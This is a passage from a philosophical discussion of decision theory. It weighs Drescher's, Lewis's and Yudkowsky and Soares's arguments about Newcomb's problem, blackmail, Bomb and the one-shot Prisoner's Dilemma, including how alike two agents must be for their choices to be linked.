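Schwarz's main example is blackmail. You can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, but functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz asks how that is relevant when the blackmail is already happening. The LessWrong user dxu replied that if you refuse to pay, you are very probably a hypothetical version of yourself in a world that never comes about, and your refusal helps to keep the real you from being blackmailed.

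When a reader drew his attention to this, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood what dxu meant, but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice. Schwarz seems right that a person deciding whether to pay cannot seriously doubt that they exist. But Drescher does not ask anyone to doubt this, since his chooser accepts that the million is there and that the choice is real.

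*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* has a better version of the argument, because a simulated chooser does exist. In Bomb, the predictor runs a simulation of you, and you cannot tell whether you are in it. If you are, taking Left burns nobody and saves the real you $100. So, according to the post, it is wrong to say that you would take Left knowing that you will burn.

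A commenter replied by changing the story so that the predictor analyses your brain without simulating you. You then can't be a simulation, but as the commenter understands it, functional decision theory still recommends Left. Another commenter, writing under MacAskill's post, observed that a selfish chooser would take Right even in the original story, because nothing they choose matters to them if they are simulated, and Left kills them if they are real. Uncertainty about whether you are simulated also doesn't favour Drescher over causal decision theory. As Neal argued about Newcomb's problem, a simulated choice causes what the predictor does next, so a causalist can take it into account too.

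### Good dispositions and good acts

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are assessing different things. Causal decision theory assesses acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to ask which way of making decisions would serve an agent best over a lifetime. He suggests using causal decision theory to assess both. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what sort of person you are. Cooperating would still be irrational, but it would come from a disposition that it is rational to have.

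Greene describes the same difference in terms of experiments. If you vary the act and hold fixed everything the act cannot cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If you vary people's decision theory and let the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends one box earn far more. Both results concern causes and effects, so a causal decision theorist can accept both.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, agrees that you should bind yourself to one-boxing before the prediction if you can. But your later self would then be carrying out a plan, not making a decision, so causalists can explain the one-boxers' wealth without admitting that one-boxing is a rational act. Drescher makes the stronger claim that a chooser standing in front of the boxes has a reason to take only one, even without having planned to.

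Demski does not think the two questions can be separated so easily. He argues that causal decision theorists choosing how to make future decisions would often pick functional decision theory, while functional decision theorists would keep their own theory. This is awkward for causal decision theorists but not contradictory, since a person can benefit from becoming someone who will later choose badly.

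Who ends up richer also depends on which predictors people meet. In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the sealed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, so those who would two-box in the original get $1,001,000 and those who would one-box get $1,000. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends judging theories only on "fair problems", and says that critics would never scrutinize other ways of making decisions this severely. Schwarz sees no reason to call his demon less fair than the original predictor.

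Drescher can reply that Newcomb's Revenge differs from the original problem. In the original, the prediction is about the choice you are now making, so he can say that knowing the rules gives you a way to get the million. In Newcomb's Revenge, the prediction is about a choice in some other game, and no choice you make now is tied to the money. Even so, the example shows that one-boxers are not richer in every possible world, so anyone who argues from their riches has to specify which worlds are relevant.

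### Keeping faith with an earlier self

A proposal for making these verdicts easier to accept circulated in July 2026. Before any blackmail happens, you would want to commit yourself to never paying. You could go further and commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. You would then act as functional decision theory recommends, including taking Left in Bomb. But you would do so out of loyalty to your past self, without having to claim that the act is rational considered on its own.

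On this reading, someone could leave the visible $1,000 without believing that the choice has any special link to the past. That makes the advice easier to understand but gives up most of what Drescher wanted to show. It is also close to Lewis's original position, since the predictor would be rewarding people who had bound themselves to act irrationally. And it gives no reason to leave the $1,000 to someone who never made the commitment and now sees a million dollars in the open box, whereas Drescher thinks that person has as much reason as anyone to leave it.

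## How alike must two agents be for one's choice to bear on the other's?

Newcomb's problem involves a predictor who has studied the chooser in detail, but Drescher wants his account to cover ordinary strangers. So in his 2009 talk, according to the transcript, he turned to a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with no predictor. Two players who cannot communicate each write down "cooperate" or "defect", and each cares only about the money they can expect from this game.

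| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | $99 each | $0 for you, $100 for the other |
| You defect | $100 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Whatever the other player does, you get $1 more by defecting. For a causal decision theorist, that settles the matter.

### Two correct solvers

Drescher assumes that both players can find the correct choice, meaning the one that maximizes their own expected payoff, and that each knows this about the other. If you cooperate, then cooperating is the correct choice, so the other player cooperates too. The same reasoning applies if you defect. You each get $99 if you both cooperate and $1 if you both defect, so you should cooperate. Drescher compares this to predicting a competent person's answer to a sum by adding up the numbers yourself.

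A causalist can agree that correct solvers choose alike, and say that they both defect. The disagreement is about what would happen if one of them chose differently. Competent people agree that 3 + 4 = 7. If you answered 8, you would have made a slip, and your competent neighbour would still answer 7. By the same reasoning, if cooperating were correct, a player who defected would have made a slip, the other would still cooperate, and the defector would collect $100 instead of $99. Cooperating would then not maximize the payoff, so it could not be correct.

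Drescher avoids this result by supposing that you remain a correct solver whatever you choose, so that the correct answer varies with your choice. On that supposition, cooperating is better. But we can't infer which supposition to make from the fact that correct solvers agree.

Drescher admits that his players are idealized. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter uses the term "superrationality" for the assumption that all players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. Drescher hoped that a weaker link holds between people of limited rationality, but he knew of no satisfactory account of it and said that "it remains an open question as far as I know". His ethics depends on whether there is such a link. In real life, the person you help is often not the person who helps you, and those who help you may never hear what you did for others. Drescher thinks you can still have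 a reason to help, even if you already know that others have helped you, just as you can have a reason to leave the $1,000 when you can already see the million.

### Lewis's replicas

Thirty years before the talk, Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had worked out what happens when the players are only roughly alike. Each of his prisoners may take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Each prisoner therefore faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor. The problem requires only some process, before, during or after the prisoner's choice, whose outcome could justify a prediction of that choice, even if nobody makes one.

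The best way to predict your choice is to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and see what it does. Lewis's replicas range from an atom-for-atom copy to a pattern of beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. Other people are usually poor replicas, but a poor one is enough to make evidential and causal decision theory disagree.

Lewis defines the "average estimated reliability" as the average of your probability that the other player cooperates if you do and your probability that the other player defects if you do. Evidential decision theory recommends giving up the small prize when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one.

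In Drescher's game, the small prize is the extra $1 for defecting and the large prize is the $99 you gain if the other player cooperates, so r = 1/99. The evidential values are

V(cooperate) = 99c

V(defect) = 100(1 − d) + 1d = 100 − 99d

Cooperating is better if (c + d)/2 is more than 50/99, or about 50.5%.

Cooperating is worth more than defecting only if it raises your estimate of the chance that the other player cooperates by just over one percentage point, so it isn't enough that people choose alike more than half the time. Suppose you think the other player is 95% likely to cooperate, whatever you do. Then c is 0.95 and d is 0.05, which average 50%. Cooperating is worth $94.05 and defecting $95.05. But if the other player is 95% likely to cooperate if you cooperate and 93% likely if you defect, the average is 51%. Cooperating is still worth $94.05, but defecting is now worth only $93.07.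 Even a shift of one percentage point may be too much to expect if you have already watched many strangers play, because you then learn little from your own choice.

An evidentialist can therefore specify numerically how alike two players must be. Drescher cannot simply adopt that number, because he wants the link between the players' choices to be more than a correlation. Lewis would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because the other player's choice does not causally depend on his. Defining similarity is thus a problem only for people who think that similarity gives them a reason to cooperate.

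### Looking for a way out

Some writers deny that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Woodward's *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006) rejects Lewis's claim outright. Wei Dai argued on LessWrong in 2009 that the two differ in an important way, and considered it a fatal flaw that Drescher's chapter on ethics ignores the difference. The incentives differ. The predictor in Newcomb's problem gains nothing from your choice, but each player in the dilemma would like to defect while the other cooperates, and so has a motive to look for a way to break the symmetry.

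One reply was that, despite the difference, deciding to search for a way to defect could itself count as defecting, or as defecting with some probability. If the players are alike in this too, both will search or neither will, and neither can expect to gain by searching. But this requires the players to be alike in more than how they answer the original question. The reply may fail if one of them is even slightly better at finding loopholes.

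The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defends cooperation with a less demanding standard. Your replica could have different hair or like different food, as long as you both decide about Prisoner's Dilemmas in the same way. According to the post, you will if you are both rational. The match does not have to be certain either. If it is 99% likely, cooperating in Drescher's game is worth $98.01 and defecting $1.99. But Lewis's rational players also decide in the same way, by working out what their acts would cause, and they both defect, so assuming that both players are rational does not settle whether they will cooperate.

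LaVictoire (2014) shows that programs able to read each other's source code can reach mutual cooperation in a one-shot dilemma without being nearly identical. This does not help Drescher's players, because they cannot inspect each other. A causalist can also explain such cooperation as ordinary causation, since what a program reads affects what it does.

### Computing the same function

Functional decision theory specifies more exactly which similarities matter. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. If two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. If one of them might be faulty, the connection is weaker but still exists.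 On this theory, a player whose twin reasons exactly as she does should likewise choose as if her decision determines what both of them will do.

The theory does not treat every correlation as relevant to a choice. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, yet Yudkowsky and Soares would smoke, because the lesion involves no computation of what anyone will decide. They add that a causal decision theorist would make a binding promise to one-box before the prediction, but would gain nothing from a binding promise not to smoke. This separates the two cases, but it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to one-box after the prediction has been made.

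Yudkowsky has a better argument that the connection between calculators is more than a shared history. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he imagines sending one calculator to Mars and another to Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You have examined both completely but have not done the multiplication, so you know only that if one shows 56,088, the other will too. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, if neither of two events causes the other and you know all their common causes, learning about one should not change what you expect of the other. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram needs an extra entry for the unknown result of the multiplication.

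A causalist can accept this entry as a record of something you do not know yet, but nobody chooses what 123 × 456 is. Yudkowsky still has to justify treating a decision as setting the result of a calculation, and Drescher has to justify treating it as setting the correct answer to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Predicting by nationality

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most predictors would not need to compute your decision function. Perhaps the Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only where you come from. Perhaps she painted the $1,000 box green because green is your favourite colour. She could predict your choice better than chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem, but functional decision theory would treat the link between your choice and her prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes.

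Demski suggested accepting that verdict, as Neal would. MacAskill answers that the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. This is a fair complaint about the theory's motivation, but it does not show that the verdict is wrong.

The degree of likeness matters more for Drescher's ethics than for his argument about Newcomb's problem. That argument works because a detailed snapshot reveals whether the past leads to one-boxing, which someone's nationality would not reveal. Strangers in real dilemmas may share only something as general as nationality. If so, his account gives them little reason to cooperate.

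MacAskill also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between a predictor and a lesion. Suppose a physical condition makes people one-box and also puts money in the box directly. Under functional decision theory, you should take both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent puts the money in because it notices the condition. Under the same theory, you should presumably take only one. If you replace that agent with simpler and simpler ones, at some point a tiny change will reverse the recommendation.

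A defender could reply that dependence comes in degrees, and that the advice changes only where the two options are about equally good, as it does at Lewis's threshold. But this reply requires a way to measure the degree of dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not provide.

### When are two calculators doing the same thing?

There may be no fact about whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours would not. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign machine is computing the negative of each sum, but if it means "positive" there, the two machines are doing the same calculation in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which reading is correct. Whether you should one-box could then depend on how somebody chooses to read the predictor's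 symbols.

Demski replied that this kind of indeterminacy is a problem for rival theories too. Causalists do disagree about which counterfactuals are true, as their answers to Ahmed's bets show. But relabelling a calculator's display does not change what the calculator causes, so notation is a problem for functional decision theory but not for causal decision theory. It is also less of a problem for Drescher's argument about the boxes, which relies on physical law rather than algorithms.

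### A father's choice

A close likeness between two agents can also lead to bad advice. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children, knowing that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might well have had none, and you would not exist. You would rather be miserable than never have existed, so the theory recommends having children, even though you already exist whatever you decide.

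Drescher's account seems to imply the same advice, since he holds that you can act for the sake of something you already know you have. He could answer that no real father and child face exactly the same choice. That is plausible, but the stricter he is about what counts as the same choice, the fewer strangers his argument for cooperation applies to.

### Supposing that arithmetic is different

If your decision function returns "defect", then it is mathematically impossible for it to return "cooperate" given the same input. To compare the two options under functional decision theory, you have to suppose that it does return "cooperate", which philosophers call a counterpossible. MacAskill's example is supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. This is little help in choosing a box, because either all of mathematics would have to be different, and the laws of physics with it, or every statement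 would be true, since anything follows from a contradiction.

Drescher's argument about Newcomb's boxes avoids this difficulty, because the past could have been different without any change to arithmetic. His argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma does not obviously avoid it, because there he drops determinism and the predictor and relies on what would follow if the correct answer to a fixed problem were different.

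Still, people do reason usefully about mathematical claims that may turn out to be impossible. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), a LessWrong post by Drescher, gives the example of mathematicians who believed that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. They did not regard this as like "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem". Someone who has not yet decided similarly does not know what their decision function will return. This makes it reasonable to consider each possible output, but it does not determine which other facts to change along with that output.

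### Drescher's own doubts

Drescher himself raised this question about timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory. He called it more promising than any other theory he knew, including his own, but wondered whether it assumed the answer it was supposed to justify. A one-boxer has to defend the inference "if I took both boxes, so would the simulation" against the alternative that the simulation might then fail to match the one-boxer's choice. Drescher thought the theory might just postulate the match, and that this would matter more when two agents are only approximately similar. He had already criticized a proposal by the philosopher Leslie (1991) that you should choose as if also choosing for others with a similar causal structure, and he suspected that Yudkowsky had formalized the same idea.

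Drescher had a similar worry about Wei Dai's related theory, which represents matching decisions with a single variable in a model of the world. He saw "quite a bit of latitude" about when two computations count as equivalent. He wrote out a model of the transparent-box problem that used separate variables for the chooser and the simulation, and it recommended taking both boxes. He believed this model was wrong but said that somebody still had to explain why, and a causal decision theorist could make the same objection.

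The 2010 post gives a case where the definition of dependence goes wrong. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor infallibly works out whether you would take only the larger box if you saw a million in it. She also works out whether some very distant digit of pi is zero, which you think is 10% likely. She puts in the million if exactly one of the two answers is yes. People who would take one box therefore see the million 90% of the time, compared with 10% for people who would take both, so Drescher thinks you should take one.

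Yudkowsky had said that a calculation depends on your decision if supposing different decisions lets you infer different things about its result. You now see the million, so you know that either you take only one box or the digit of pi is zero, but not both. Supposing that you take one box lets you infer that the digit is not zero, and supposing that you take both lets you infer that it is. By Yudkowsky's test, the digit therefore depends on your decision. The million would then be there whichever you chose, so timeless decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

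In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky calls this "an unfinished part of the theory". He suggests treating mathematical facts you learn by observation differently from those you work out. Drescher was not convinced that the distinction holds, because reading the output of a theorem-proving program seems to be both observing a fact and working it out.

The same discussion includes a case in which a reliable informant tells you that you and Agent X will make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky says that this alone is no reason to cooperate, because X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Other participants give the evidentialist answer that the reason for the match is irrelevant, since only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible. Yudkowsky requires the choices to match because they come from the same reasoning, and Drescher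 needs something similar if his link is to be more than a correlation.

In 2009 Drescher proposed a way to decide which facts to hold fixed when choosing an act. Under his "metacircular decision theory", you first ignore whichever set of facts leads to the best outcome when ignored, then use the remaining facts to choose an act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you would keep the fact that the other player's reasoning is equivalent to yours and ignore what either of you will actually do. Yudkowsky objected that judging which set leads to the best outcome already requires a decision theory. Someone who starts as a causal decision theorist at 7 a.m. would see a benefit in one-boxing for predictions made after 7 a.m., but not for earlier ones. Drescher soon described his proposal as "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct".

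Drescher still thought that he and Yudkowsky could cooperate in a one-off dilemma, because at some level of abstraction they would be carrying out the same computation. But he did not want to identify himself with that computation, since he cared about his own winnings and not Yudkowsky's. He preferred to say that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too. This applies the subjunctive link to two people who are clearly not copies of each other, and he had no finished theory of when that link holds.

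A LessWrong participant reported that Drescher had come to find both the book's approach and the metacircular one inadequate. According to this second-hand report, Drescher thought Dai's theory was more promising but might not be right either. Since that theory also recommends one-boxing, the report suggests that he was still looking for a better justification for his verdicts and had not adopted causal decision theory.
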